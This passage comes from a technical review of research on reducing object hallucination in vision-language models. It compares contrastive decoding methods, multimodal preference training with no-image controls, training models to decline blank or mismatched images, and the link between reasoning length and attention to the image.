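They chose that constant using the same questions they scored it on, which gives it a small advantage. A fairer comparison uses a constant equal to the visual method's average adjustment, which scored 86.48%. The visual method scored lower than this, so varying the adjustment from question to question lowered its score.

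Bendre and colleagues also tested two related methods. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image clear and adds a misleading instruction to the second prompt. Self-introspective decoding (SID) runs the second pass with only the parts of the image that received the least attention. Their AUCs were 0.639 and 0.691 respectively, so their adjustments were somewhat selective. SID still pushed most hallucinations towards "yes", but less strongly than it pushed correct answers. It was the only one of the three methods to beat greedy decoding, scoring 85.89%, but a constant equal to its average adjustment scored higher, at 86.43%.

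### Free descriptions

POPE answers are one word long, so a general push towards "yes" can explain much of the results. Descriptions have no such answer to favour, so Bendre and colleagues had three models describe 500 COCO images in detail. The table gives CHAIR-s, the share of descriptions that mention at least one absent object, so lower is better. The visual method and SID both use sampling with the plausibility constraint.

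| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Constraint and random noise | 51.4% | – | – |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best with every model. The visual method adds the subtraction to the constraint, which made the results about four to five points worse than the constraint alone on all three models.

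For the random-noise control, Bendre and colleagues replaced the subtraction with random numbers that had a similar average and spread. LLaVA then described absent objects less often than with the real subtraction. The result with noise was also close to the result with the constraint alone, which suggests that small random changes to the scores do little harm.

Yin and colleagues had already compared the visual method with plain greedy decoding on descriptions, selecting tokens greedily in both cases. CHAIR-s rose from 21.6% with plain greedy decoding to 25.4% with the visual method. The two papers' percentages aren't comparable, but plain greedy decoding did better in both.

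SID with LLaVA is a partial exception, since it did better than the constraint alone but not as well as greedy decoding. Bendre and colleagues found that, among the ten highest-scoring candidates for each token, SID raised the scores of 58.7% of real objects and lowered those of 61.2% of absent ones. Of the nine combinations of model and method, only this one clearly showed the intended pattern.

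They conclude that the constraint improves descriptions by making sampling behave more like greedy decoding. This seems right in direction, but the effect is much weaker than on yes-or-no questions. At its usual setting of β = 0.1, the constraint raised the word overlap between LLaVA's sampled and greedy answers from 0.34 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Bendre and colleagues also don't report how long the descriptions were or how many real objects they mentioned, so greedy decoding may have had an advantage if its descriptions were less detailed. The models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the internal analysis covers one of them on one benchmark. LLaVA-v1.5 dates from 2023, and larger or newer models may respond differently to a noisy image.

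### Other contrasts do better on multiple-choice questions

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, argue that the visual method's failure doesn't extend to every kind of contrast. For each of 2,000 COCO images, they asked LLaVA-v1.5-7B to choose which of five objects was present, so the model could not simply answer "yes" more often. They also turned off the plausibility constraint.

For each question, they compared how much the contrast raised the score of the real object with how much it raised the average score of the absent ones:

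margin = (z − z*) for the real object − average (z − z*) for the absent objects.

A positive margin means the contrast favours the real object. The tests covered the three earlier methods and AvisC, whose second pass keeps only the parts of the image that receive unusually high attention.

| Decoding | Questions with a positive margin | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
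| Sampling | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

The visual method usually favoured absent objects, and increasing its strength made this worse. The other contrasts mostly favoured the real object, but this depends on the model. With InstructBLIP-13B, ICD had a positive margin on only 5.6% of questions, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%.

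Even a positive margin doesn't necessarily mean that a contrast corrects errors. Suppose the second pass gives every option the same score. With α = 1, the subtraction doubles the gaps between the original scores, so an answer that was 60% likely against one alternative becomes 69% likely. The order of the options stays the same, so greedy decoding would give the same answer. But sampling would pick the most likely option more often, and the margin would be positive wherever the model already preferred the real object. Chen and colleagues used sampling throughout, so some of the gains may come from this sharpening.

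The baseline matters in judging AvisC's POPE results, which show an improvement over sampling but not over greedy decoding. AvisC recognised 76.0% of present objects, against 74.4% for sampling, and gave false "yes" answers on 7.0% of absent ones, against 8.1%. Bendre and colleagues' counts for the same model and the same kind of questions imply that greedy decoding recognised 76.7% of present objects and gave false "yes" answers on only 5.7% of absent ones, though the two experiments may differ in other details.

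The multiple-choice results also don't predict which methods improve descriptions. On AMBER, a benchmark that includes image descriptions, AvisC raised the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 46.4% to 48.0%. SID lowered it to 39.0% and raised coverage, the share of objects in the images that the descriptions mention, from 50.7% to 52.2%. The higher coverage makes this a better result than fewer hallucinations alone, but the baseline was again sampling.

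### Newer methods on open-ended tasks

GACD, the method from *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), improved on greedy decoding in free-form descriptions. It uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in each part of the input would alter the model's scores, to estimate how strongly the next token depends on the image and on the text.

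When the next word is a noun, the second pass keeps only the parts of the image linked to objects that the description has already mentioned. Subtracting the second pass's scores gives more weight to the rest of the image. This is meant to stop the model from adding a beer, for instance, just because it has mentioned a fork and a spoon. For other words, the second pass uses no image. The method chooses α separately for each token so that the image and the text have about equal influence, and it can end a description early when the image's influence becomes too small.

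Ending early could reduce hallucinations by making descriptions shorter, so the table also shows the method without early ending. CHAIR-i is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, and coverage is the share of objects in the image that the description mentions.

| Model and decoding | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | Coverage | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-v1.5, greedy | 48.8% | 13.4% | 78.6% | 99.8 |
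| GACD without early stopping | 46.2% | 11.3% | 79.4% | 95.5 |
| Full GACD | 41.0% | 10.9% | 77.3% | 85.0 |
| InstructBLIP, greedy | 57.8% | 16.5% | 73.6% | 101.3 |
| GACD without early stopping | 53.2% | 14.0% | 74.6% | 105.7 |
| Full GACD | 47.4% | 13.4% | 72.3% | 93.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2, greedy | 59.2% | 17.6% | 75.8% | 105.3 |
| GACD without early stopping | 52.3% | 14.2% | 78.0% | 95.5 |
| Full GACD | 45.0% | 12.4% | 74.9% | 83.5 |

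Early stopping accounts for half or more of the drop in CHAIR-s on each model. But even without it, all three models hallucinated less and mentioned more of the objects in the images. InstructBLIP's descriptions were also slightly longer, so brevity can't explain its improvement.

On AMBER, the full method also cut the share of descriptions with a hallucination by 1.2 to 10.1 points in three newer models (LLaVA-v1.6, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2), without lowering coverage. This is the best evidence so far that a contrastive method can help with open-ended answers about images. A random-noise control would show how much of the gain depends on the gradients. The method needs access to the model's internals, and it increased the time per question on POPE from 191 to 385 milliseconds.

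Wang and colleagues also report a result for the original visual method that conflicts with Yin and colleagues' finding. With LLaVA-v1.5, the method lowered CHAIR-s from 48.8% to 44.8%, but the descriptions became 10% shorter and coverage fell by 1.8 points, so the improvement may come partly from describing less of each image. With InstructBLIP, CHAIR-s rose from 57.8% to 63.4%.

The size of an improvement can also depend heavily on the test. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SAFE, which replaces the image features with zeros in the second pass and penalises tokens whose probability hardly changes. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions about images, SAFE reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's answers that contained a hallucination to 44%, from 76% with beam search, which keeps several promising texts at once and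 looks for the most probable one.

On COCO descriptions, the gain over beam search was much smaller. CHAIR-s fell from 56.2% to 53.0%, but coverage also fell, from 76.4% to 74.6%, and the descriptions were shorter. The number of hallucinated tokens per 100 barely changed, from 16.2 to 16.0. The signal behind the penalty was also weak at identifying hallucinated tokens in descriptions, with an AUC of 0.588. Zhao and colleagues warn that the MMHal-Bench result relies on a single GPT-based judge, which may favour SAFE's more cautious answers. Their baselines did not include greedy decoding.

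## Training that can succeed without using the image

Unlike contrastive decoding, preference training changes a model's weights. Researchers have also extended it from text to images. A 2024 control experiment showed that the image version could work about as well with every image removed from the training data.

### How direct preference optimization works

Much of this work uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. To reduce hallucination, developers mark the more accurate answer in each pair as preferred. For each answer, DPO measures how far training has changed its probability:

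r(answer) = log [π(answer | question) ÷ π_ref(answer | question)].

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. The loss, which training tries to lower, is

loss = −log σ(β × [r(preferred) − r(rejected)]).

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy.

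Suppose the question is where Einstein was born, and the frozen copy gives "Ulm" and "Munich" a probability of 40% each. At the start both values of r are 0, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training raises "Ulm" to 60% and lowers "Munich" to 20%, the loss with β = 0.1 falls to 0.640. But if "Ulm" drops to 20% and "Munich" to 2%, the loss falls further, to 0.585. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two values of r, so the correct answer can become less likely during training.

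Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that training on preference pairs can make long text more accurate. To apply DPO to images, developers add the image to the question in both formulas and change nothing else.

### The same training without the images

In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a small vision-language model, Bunny-v1.0-3B, on 10,000 preference pairs about images. They repeated the training on the same pairs without the images. On the MMHalBench questions, where GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 6, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

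Preference training can succeed without using the image because the preferred and rejected answers often differ in ways that are visible in the text. For example, if a picture shows a plate of broccoli and no fork, the preferred answer might be "a plate of broccoli" and the rejected one "a plate of broccoli and a fork in a busy restaurant". The model can lower the loss by learning to favor answers with fewer incidental details, without using the image to check for a fork.

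The control is limited because DPO with images improved Bunny only slightly. Its score rose from 2.11 to 2.28, and the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 58% to 56%. Training without images could easily match such a small gain. The experiment is good evidence that DPO learned little from these images, but weaker evidence about training that produces larger gains. It also covered only one model and one set of preference pairs.

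### Comparing one answer under two images

Wang and colleagues proposed a method, MDPO, that adds a second comparison. It keeps the preferred answer the same and changes the image:

image loss = −log σ(β × [r(preferred, original image) − r(preferred, cropped image)]).

The cropped image is a random piece covering less than 20% of the original, which is usually too little to support the answer. If training makes the answer more likely by the same factor for both images, this loss stays at 0.693, so learning which wording tends to win does not reduce it. MDPO also has a third term, called an anchor, that penalises the model when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was before training. The anchor addresses the problem in the "Ulm" example.

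The table shows results on MMHalBench and on image descriptions from AMBER.

| Model and training | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench answers with a hallucination | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bunny-v1.0-3B, original | 2.11 | 58% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| MDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, original | 2.19 | 57% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
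| DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| MDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

MDPO did better than DPO on both models, but Bunny's coverage fell eight points from the original, so some of Bunny's improvement may come from describing less of each image. LLaVA's result is more convincing because its descriptions contained fewer hallucinations and covered slightly more objects than before training.

About half of MDPO's gain over DPO on MMHalBench, when each was used to train Bunny, came from one of the eight question types: questions that assume something false about the picture. Bunny scored 1.50 on these after DPO and 4.17 after MDPO. This fits MDPO's purpose, since looking at the picture would help a model reject a false assumption. On questions about attributes such as colour, however, Bunny scored 3.92 before any preference training, 3.25 after DPO and 3.08 after MDPO.

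The results also depend on which wrong image is used. When Wang and colleagues trained Bunny with an unrelated picture instead of the crop, 40.7% of its descriptions in a separate test mentioned an absent object, compared with 27.0% with the crop. An unrelated picture is easy to distinguish from the correct one, so the model doesn't need to learn to check details.

### Later versions and re-runs

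*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) describes a mathematical flaw in the image comparison. In the theory behind DPO, the full reward for an answer includes a term that depends on the question and image but not on the answer. This term cancels in ordinary DPO, which compares two answers to the same question about the same image, but it doesn't cancel when the images differ. The remainder varies between training examples and shifts the boundary between the preferred and rejected cases by an amount that training can't control.

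In *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a single wrong image teaches the model to notice only one kind of difference. If the original image shows a red apple and the wrong one shows a green apple, the model may learn about colour but still confuse apples with pears. Their method, MISP-DPO, uses three wrong images chosen to differ from the original in varied ways.

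They also retrained three models with the earlier methods. The table gives the share of MMHalBench answers with a hallucination.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 51.0% | 18.1% | 22.3% |
| DPO | 37.5% | 11.5% | 18.8% |
| MDPO | 49.8% | 14.9% | 21.3% |
| Three random wrong images | 36.5% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| MISP-DPO | 32.3% | 11.5% | 13.5% |

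Here MDPO did worse than ordinary DPO on all three models, the reverse of the original finding. On the two Qwen models, the difference was only two or three answers. The settings may also have put MDPO at a disadvantage. Li, Wang and colleagues ran MDPO at its original β of 0.1 but their own method at 0.5, and they found that their method got worse at 0.1. Their preference pairs also differed, with detailed human corrections that may have given ordinary DPO more to learn from. They did not run a no-image control, so we can't tell from the table whether DPO's larger gains depended on the images.

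Several methods from 2026 address other parts of the problem:

- Wu, Wang and He (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, found that models in multimodal preference training often fail to distinguish an image from a version with its critical content removed. They add preference signals based on the image to make models more sensitive to such changes.
- *DA-DPO* (2026) takes account of how difficult each preference pair is, to limit overfitting.
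- *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concentrates training according to the model's uncertainty. Its authors argue that earlier methods such as TPO and V-DPO rely too much on the model's own estimate of how far its answer depends on the image.

*SARGO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses the loss of coverage. It uses reinforcement learning on photographs whose objects annotators have labelled. Its reward penalises a description for mentioning absent objects and for covering fewer real objects than the original model's description of the same photograph. Each cell below gives the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination, followed by coverage.

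| Model | Original | MDPO | SARGO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 60.8%, 74.2% | 44.1%, 68.8% | 36.7%, 76.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5%, 74.7% | 43.6%, 68.8% | 40.1%, 76.3% |
| Gemma3-4B | 54.0%, 68.7% | 52.8%, 69.0% | 35.6%, 70.2% |

MDPO again lowered coverage on the two Qwen models, whereas SARGO reduced hallucination and raised coverage on all three. When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the part of the reward that discourages short and repetitive answers, only 6.8% of the 4B Qwen model's descriptions contained a hallucination, but coverage fell to 58.0%. The reward is also hard to get without using the image. A request to describe an image gives few clues about what is in it, so a model that ignored the image would mostly have to guess.

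### The same control in reinforcement learning

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied the no-image control to reinforcement learning on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B in four ways: with the diagram, with a description of it, with no image, and with a plain grey image. Before training, the model solved 17.5% of the test problems with the diagram and 9.0% with a grey image.

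| Shown during training | Gain when tested with the diagram | Gain when tested with a grey image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagram | 23.8 points | 1.9 points |
| Description of the diagram | 17.1 points | 2.4 points |
| No image | 13.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Grey image | 12.5 points | 1.4 points |

Training without any visual information produced more than half of the full gain. Training a larger 7B model on grey images produced 78% of it. Yet all the gains nearly vanished when the researchers removed the diagram from the test. The models needed diagrams to answer, but much of their improvement came from something other than learning to read them. The researchers could not have discovered this by removing the image only at test time.

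Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeePhys Pro*, found the same with physics problems, even after a language model had selected training problems that seemed to need their images. They wrote several versions of each test problem, from text only to a single image containing everything. Training Qwen3-VL-4B with real images raised its accuracy from 9.9% to 18.3% on the text version and from 6.4% to 10.8% on the image version. Training it with all-black images instead raised its accuracy to 20.9% and 13.0%, respectively.

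Thousands of problems share patterns in their wording, formulas and typical answers, even if an individual problem can't be solved without its diagram. To test whether the model was using these patterns, Xiang and colleagues trained it on black images and also deleted some or all of the text. Training still raised accuracy on the MathVerse benchmark by up to 26.6 points when a quarter of the text was deleted, but the gain was almost zero when all of it was.

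Training without images can sometimes help. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) found that training first on visual questions without the images, then normally with them, raised overall benchmark scores. The largest gains were on questions that depend on knowledge, but scores fell on questions about reading text and charts, where a model has to take specific details from the image.

A model's benchmark score can rise while its visual skill declines. Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model for longer on real geometry diagrams and also let training change its image encoder. Its benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%. In a separate test, the model had to find a named point in two versions of a plot and read its coordinate correctly in both, and its success rate fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

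The researchers then designed a task that the model could not solve from the text. The model sees a plot of labelled points and must give the x-coordinate of the lowest one. In a paired plot, that point is shifted sideways, so the same question has a different answer. After training on such plots, the 7B model's accuracy on denser, unfamiliar plots rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. In a shorter comparison, training with real plots gave large gains and training with grey images gave almost none. Adding a description that revealed the answer to the prompt gave the model an easier way to earn the reward, and the gain from the same images was only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 without the description.

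These studies measured correct answers in geometry and physics, not false statements in descriptions. Misreading a point on a plot is a faithfulness error, but a model that learns to avoid it may still describe a fork that isn't in a photograph.

### Why ignoring the image costs so little

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, calculate how much a model loses by ignoring images. Their argument concerns ordinary training, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Let A be the answer, V the image and Q the question. The best possible model has an average loss of H(A|Q,V), the uncertainty that remains about the answer after seeing both the question and the image. The best model that ignores the image has a loss of H(A|Q), the uncertainty after seeing only the question. The difference is

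H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A;V|Q),

which is the information the image adds once the question is known.

Suppose the question is "What colour is the banana?", every banana in the training data is yellow or green, and the picture always makes the colour clear. A model that reads the pictures perfectly has a loss of 0. If 95% of the bananas are yellow, the best model that ignores them gives "yellow" a probability of 95% every time. Its average loss is

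−0.95 log 0.95 − 0.05 log 0.05 = 0.199.

| Bananas that are yellow | Extra loss from ignoring the picture | Accuracy from always answering "yellow" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.693 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.500 | 80% |
| 95% | 0.199 | 95% |
| 99% | 0.056 | 99% |

The easier an answer is to predict from the question, the less a model gains from using the image. If 95% of the bananas in a dataset are yellow, a model that always answers "yellow" is 95% accurate but wrong about every green banana. All of its errors are on images that differ from what the question suggests.

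Images add much more information in some tasks than in others. When Ahmed and colleagues tested five commercial models, the image raised accuracy by about 1 point on one set of medical questions and by 77 points on questions about scanned documents. A request to describe an image reveals little about what it shows, so the first words of the description depend heavily on the image. Later words may depend on it less, because the text already written can be enough to suggest them. For example, a mention of broccoli can suggest a fork beside it.

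The calculation shows that ordinary training gives a model that ignores its images little reason to change when questions nearly determine their answers, but it does not prove that a model will ignore them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that models lean towards the text because the language part is trained extensively before it receives any images. Although DPO uses a different loss, the image similarly adds little when the wording is enough to identify the preferred answer.

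Ordinary training leaves a second gap. Every question comes with the right image, so the loss never depends on what the model does with a blank or unrelated one. Ahmed and colleagues propose that, when given such an image, the model answers as if it had seen the most likely picture for the question. They call this answer a mirage, a term from Asadi and colleagues, who also found the behaviour in frontier models.

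### Training a model to decline

The remedy that Ahmed and colleagues propose, called TIDE, has two stages. The first trains only the component that converts image features for the language model. For each question, it compares the correct image with four wrong ones:

loss = −log [exp(s₀/0.2) ÷ Σ exp(s_k/0.2)],

where s₀ is the score of the correct image and the sum covers all five. If the scores can't tell the images apart, the loss is log 5, or 1.61. Training lowers it by raising the correct image's score above the others.

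The second stage trains small adapters in the language model. It shows each question with four kinds of image:

- With the correct image, the model learns to give the correct answer.
- With a blank image, it learns to say that it can't answer because the image is blank.
- With a wrong image from the same domain, such as another chest X-ray, it learns to say that the image doesn't show what the question asks about.
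- With a wrong image from another domain, such as a scanned form instead of an X-ray, it learns to give the same reply.

Ahmed and colleagues prove that if images carry some information, a model that ignores them cannot minimise the ordinary loss combined with a contrast like the one in the first stage. But the theorem covers a different contrast from the one used in TIDE. The theorem's contrast scores an image by how much it raises the log-probability of the correct answer compared with a blank image, whereas TIDE's scores the similarity between the model's representations of the question and the image, without using the answer. When they trained the theorem's version in a preliminary study, the share of ungrounded answers fell only from 75.9% to 71.8%.

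The second stage seems to account for nearly all of the reduction in ungrounded answers. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the first stage alone raised the rate of ungrounded answers from 45.0% to 72.6%. In one run on development questions, the second stage alone reached 6.1%, and the two stages together reached 6.0%. The second stage alone also had a lower rate of false abstention, declining 22.2% of questions shown with the correct image, compared with 29.2% for the two together.

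### Results on invalid images

The main test has 1,000 questions from ten domains, including X-rays, scanned documents and video frames. Each question appears with the same four kinds of image. A language model judges the answers using captions of the images. When the image is blank or wrong, an answer counts as ungrounded unless it points out the problem or describes what the image shows.

Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models, three of them more than once with different random seeds, for a total of 15 configurations. Before training, between 45.0% and 88.2% of answers to invalid images were ungrounded. Training lowered the rate in every configuration, to between 2.9% and 18.1%. The judge probably overstates these rates, because in a sample that people also checked, its rate was 39% and theirs was 25%.

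The next table gives the second stage's results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on development questions and shows which training examples matter. The first four numeric columns give rates of ungrounded answers.

| Training examples | All invalid images | Blank | Same domain | Other domain | False abstention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
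| Correct images only | 96.4% | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Correct and blank images | 61.1% | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Generic refusals | 77.3% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 6.1% | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Random wrong images instead of selected ones | 5.8% | 0% | 16.2% | 1.2% | 24.0% |

The original model sometimes pointed out that an image was blank or unrelated. Training only on correct images almost eliminated this behavior because it always rewarded an answer. Adding blank images taught the model to decline when an image was blank, but not when it was unrelated.

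For the generic refusals, the researchers kept the correct images and added unanswerable text questions, with the same refusal wording. The model learned to refuse some questions, but not to check whether it had the right image. Two more runs gave similar results. The deciding factor was whether the model saw the same question both with images that supported an answer and with images that didn't. Random wrong images worked as well as carefully selected ones.

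### The cost of declining

False abstention ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 2.6% before training. The runs with the fewest ungrounded answers declined the most valid questions. The lowest rate of ungrounded answers in the study, 2.9%, came from a run of InternVL3-8B that declined 44.3% of questions with the correct image. Its accuracy on all questions with the correct image fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. The other run of that model had 13.5% ungrounded answers and 6.2% false abstention.

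Much of this variation reflects how readily each trained model declines to answer, which developers can adjust after training. Ahmed and colleagues made the first token of the refusal less likely, which cut one Qwen run's false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0%, while ungrounded answers rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. A comparison between methods is therefore fair only if their false abstention rates are the same.

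Filtering the original model's answers can work almost as well as training. The researchers used SigLIP, a separate model that scores how well an image matches a text, to block questions that didn't fit their images. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B on development questions, the filter also left 6.0% ungrounded answers, with false abstention of 25.8%. The trained model answered more of the valid questions correctly (45.4% versus 38.4%). On most of the other models, training also left fewer ungrounded answers than the filter at the same rate of false abstention.

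Wrong images from the same domain remain the hardest case. Averaged over the four Qwen runs, ungrounded answers fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on images from another domain, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on images from the same domain. If a hospital system attaches another patient's X-ray to a question, the model may still answer as if it had the right one.

TIDE does not clearly reduce hallucination when the image is valid. On HallusionBench, which tests for errors about images the model can see, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 56.7% after training, well within sampling error. The correct answers in the training data had a median length of only three tokens. A model trained this way might decline to describe a blank image but still mention a nonexistent fork when describing a real one.

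## Longer reasoning and longer answers about images

Developers often reduce errors on text problems by having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. With text, the model can quote the evidence directly. With an image, it has to describe the evidence in words, and later steps build on any mistakes in that description. The reasoning also puts more text between the image and the answer, which could strengthen the language prior.

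### Reasoning models and their base model

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with Qwen2.5-VL, the vision-language model they were all trained from. On five benchmarks that mainly test perception, the reasoning models hallucinated more than Qwen2.5-VL at both sizes tested (3 and 7 billion parameters). Models trained by reinforcement learning alone did better than those that first imitated written examples of reasoning. Yu and colleagues described the opposite pattern for factual questions in text.

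Other results are more mixed. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (Qian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared six reasoning models with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All six beat it on the easiest part of POPE, which asks about randomly chosen objects. On the hardest part, and on the open-ended questions of MMHal-Bench, three scored higher and three lower.

### Changing only the length

Reasoning models differ from their base model in training as well as in how much they write. To isolate length, Liu and colleagues took five reasoning models and varied it in three ways:

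- They capped the number of reasoning tokens.
- They stopped the model partway and added the word "Wait", which made it continue.
- They subtracted the average hidden state during short reasoning from the average during long reasoning, and added a multiple of the difference to every layer. A positive multiple lengthens the reasoning and a negative one shortens it.

Accuracy generally rose and then fell as the reasoning grew. It peaked at longer reasoning on mathematics problems with diagrams than on MMHal-Bench, where short or moderate reasoning worked best. Accuracy fell on both kinds of task when the reasoning was left empty, so removing it entirely does not solve the problem for these models. The third technique may change more than length, because models tend to write more on hard questions and the difference could partly encode difficulty.

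To summarise performance over all lengths, Liu and colleagues propose a score called RH-AUC. At each length they measure reasoning accuracy R and perception accuracy H, rescale both to run from 0 to 1, and sort the results by R. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

RH-AUC = Σ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) × (Hᵢ + Hᵢ₊₁) ÷ 2.

Suppose reasoning accuracy is 40%, 45% and 50% at three lengths, and perception accuracy is 60%, 62% and 58%. After rescaling, R is 0, 0.5 and 1, H is 0.5, 1 and 0, and the area is 0.625. If Liu and colleagues rescaled each model separately, a model with perception accuracy 30 points lower at every length would get the same score.

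Their results suggest that this happened. ThinkLite-VL-7B has a perception accuracy of 63.3%, a reasoning accuracy of 50.4% and an RH-AUC of 0.52. Ocean-R1-3B is less accurate on both, at 52.8% and 45.6%, but has a slightly higher RH-AUC of 0.53. RH-AUC describes how the balance between perception and reasoning shifts with reasoning length, so it can't be used alone to choose the more accurate model.

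### Whether attention to the image fades

Liu and colleagues attribute the extra hallucination to reduced attention to the image. To produce each token, a model gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1. The reasoning models gave image tokens a smaller share of the total than the base model did, and the share shrank further when the researchers made the models reason for longer.

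*IKOD* (2025) reports a similar decline during responses from eight vision-language models. The image's share fell by 26% in InstructBLIP and by 53% to 80% in the others. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) reports that the steepest loss comes early, after about the first 20% of the response.

Some of this decline occurs because added text dilutes the image's share. Suppose a prompt has 500 image tokens and 50 text tokens, all with equal weight. The image's share is 91%. After 500 tokens of reasoning, it is 48%, even though all tokens still have equal weight. But dilution can't be the whole explanation, because it should be fastest in models with few image tokens, and the image's share fell least in InstructBLIP, which has only 32.

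It is also unclear whether low attention to the image predicts hallucination. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) found that it did, based on about 3,000 object words in 500 descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues) tested the same model and found that the image's share of attention detected hallucinations no better than chance (AUC 0.449). An object's position in the description was a much better predictor (AUC 0.707).

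The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. The first used attention scores from before they were normalized to add up to 1, so a longer text doesn't automatically dilute them. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) also found no significant drop in total image attention when models hallucinated. According to *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026), attention for hallucinated words is scattered across the image, while attention for real objects is concentrated on the object. Hallucination may therefore depend more on how attention is distributed across the image than on the total amount.

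### What attention can show about cause

Attention maps are observational, so they can't by themselves show that low attention to the image causes a model to invent objects. Invented objects tend to appear late in a description, when the image's share of attention is also low, but the two could coincide without one causing the other. Low attention may also be harmless, because once a model has correctly written "a plate of broccoli", it can rely on those words instead of the picture.

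Experiments that remove the image partway through a response test how much the model still depends on it. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that early removal lowered accuracy and that later removal lowered it less. Early removal hurt more on mathematics and logic problems than on HallusionBench, a test for errors about images. These results fit the idea that models often extract the visual information they need near the start of a response, but they don't show whether processing the image again would have caught more errors.

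In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), researchers either showed the model the image again at regular intervals or inserted sentences such as "I have to look back" into its reasoning. Both methods sharply increased attention to the image and improved reasoning. The researchers conclude that visual forgetting is the fundamental cause of the problem, but the results don't establish this, because a remedy can help without acting on the original cause. The insertions also interrupt the reasoning and may encourage checking in general, so a useful control would insert an irrelevant picture or a reminder to check the arithmetic.

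Changing the attention weights directly is a more precise intervention. *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2025) does this separately for image and text, and uses the effects to argue that attention is a causal mechanism for hallucination. But the weights add up to 1, so increasing the weight on the image reduces the weight on everything else.

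*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) examines two possible reasons a model answers "yes" too often. The model may pay too little attention to the image, or too much to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. The study compares increasing attention to the image alone with moving attention from the system prompt to the image, the text or both. If moving attention works better, too little attention to the image is not the whole problem.

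### Errors in associative steps

Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, note that attention also fades in models that don't write out their reasoning. They looked for a cause specific to reasoning models and found what they call divergent thinking, where the model moves from one idea to the next by association. For example, it might mention a plate of broccoli, infer a restaurant meal, and add a fork.

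GPT-5 labelled segments of one model's reasoning as divergent or normal, and three people checked the labels. Divergent segments had about five times the hallucination rate of normal ones. This comparison may be partly circular, since mentioning something that isn't in the picture makes a segment look divergent.

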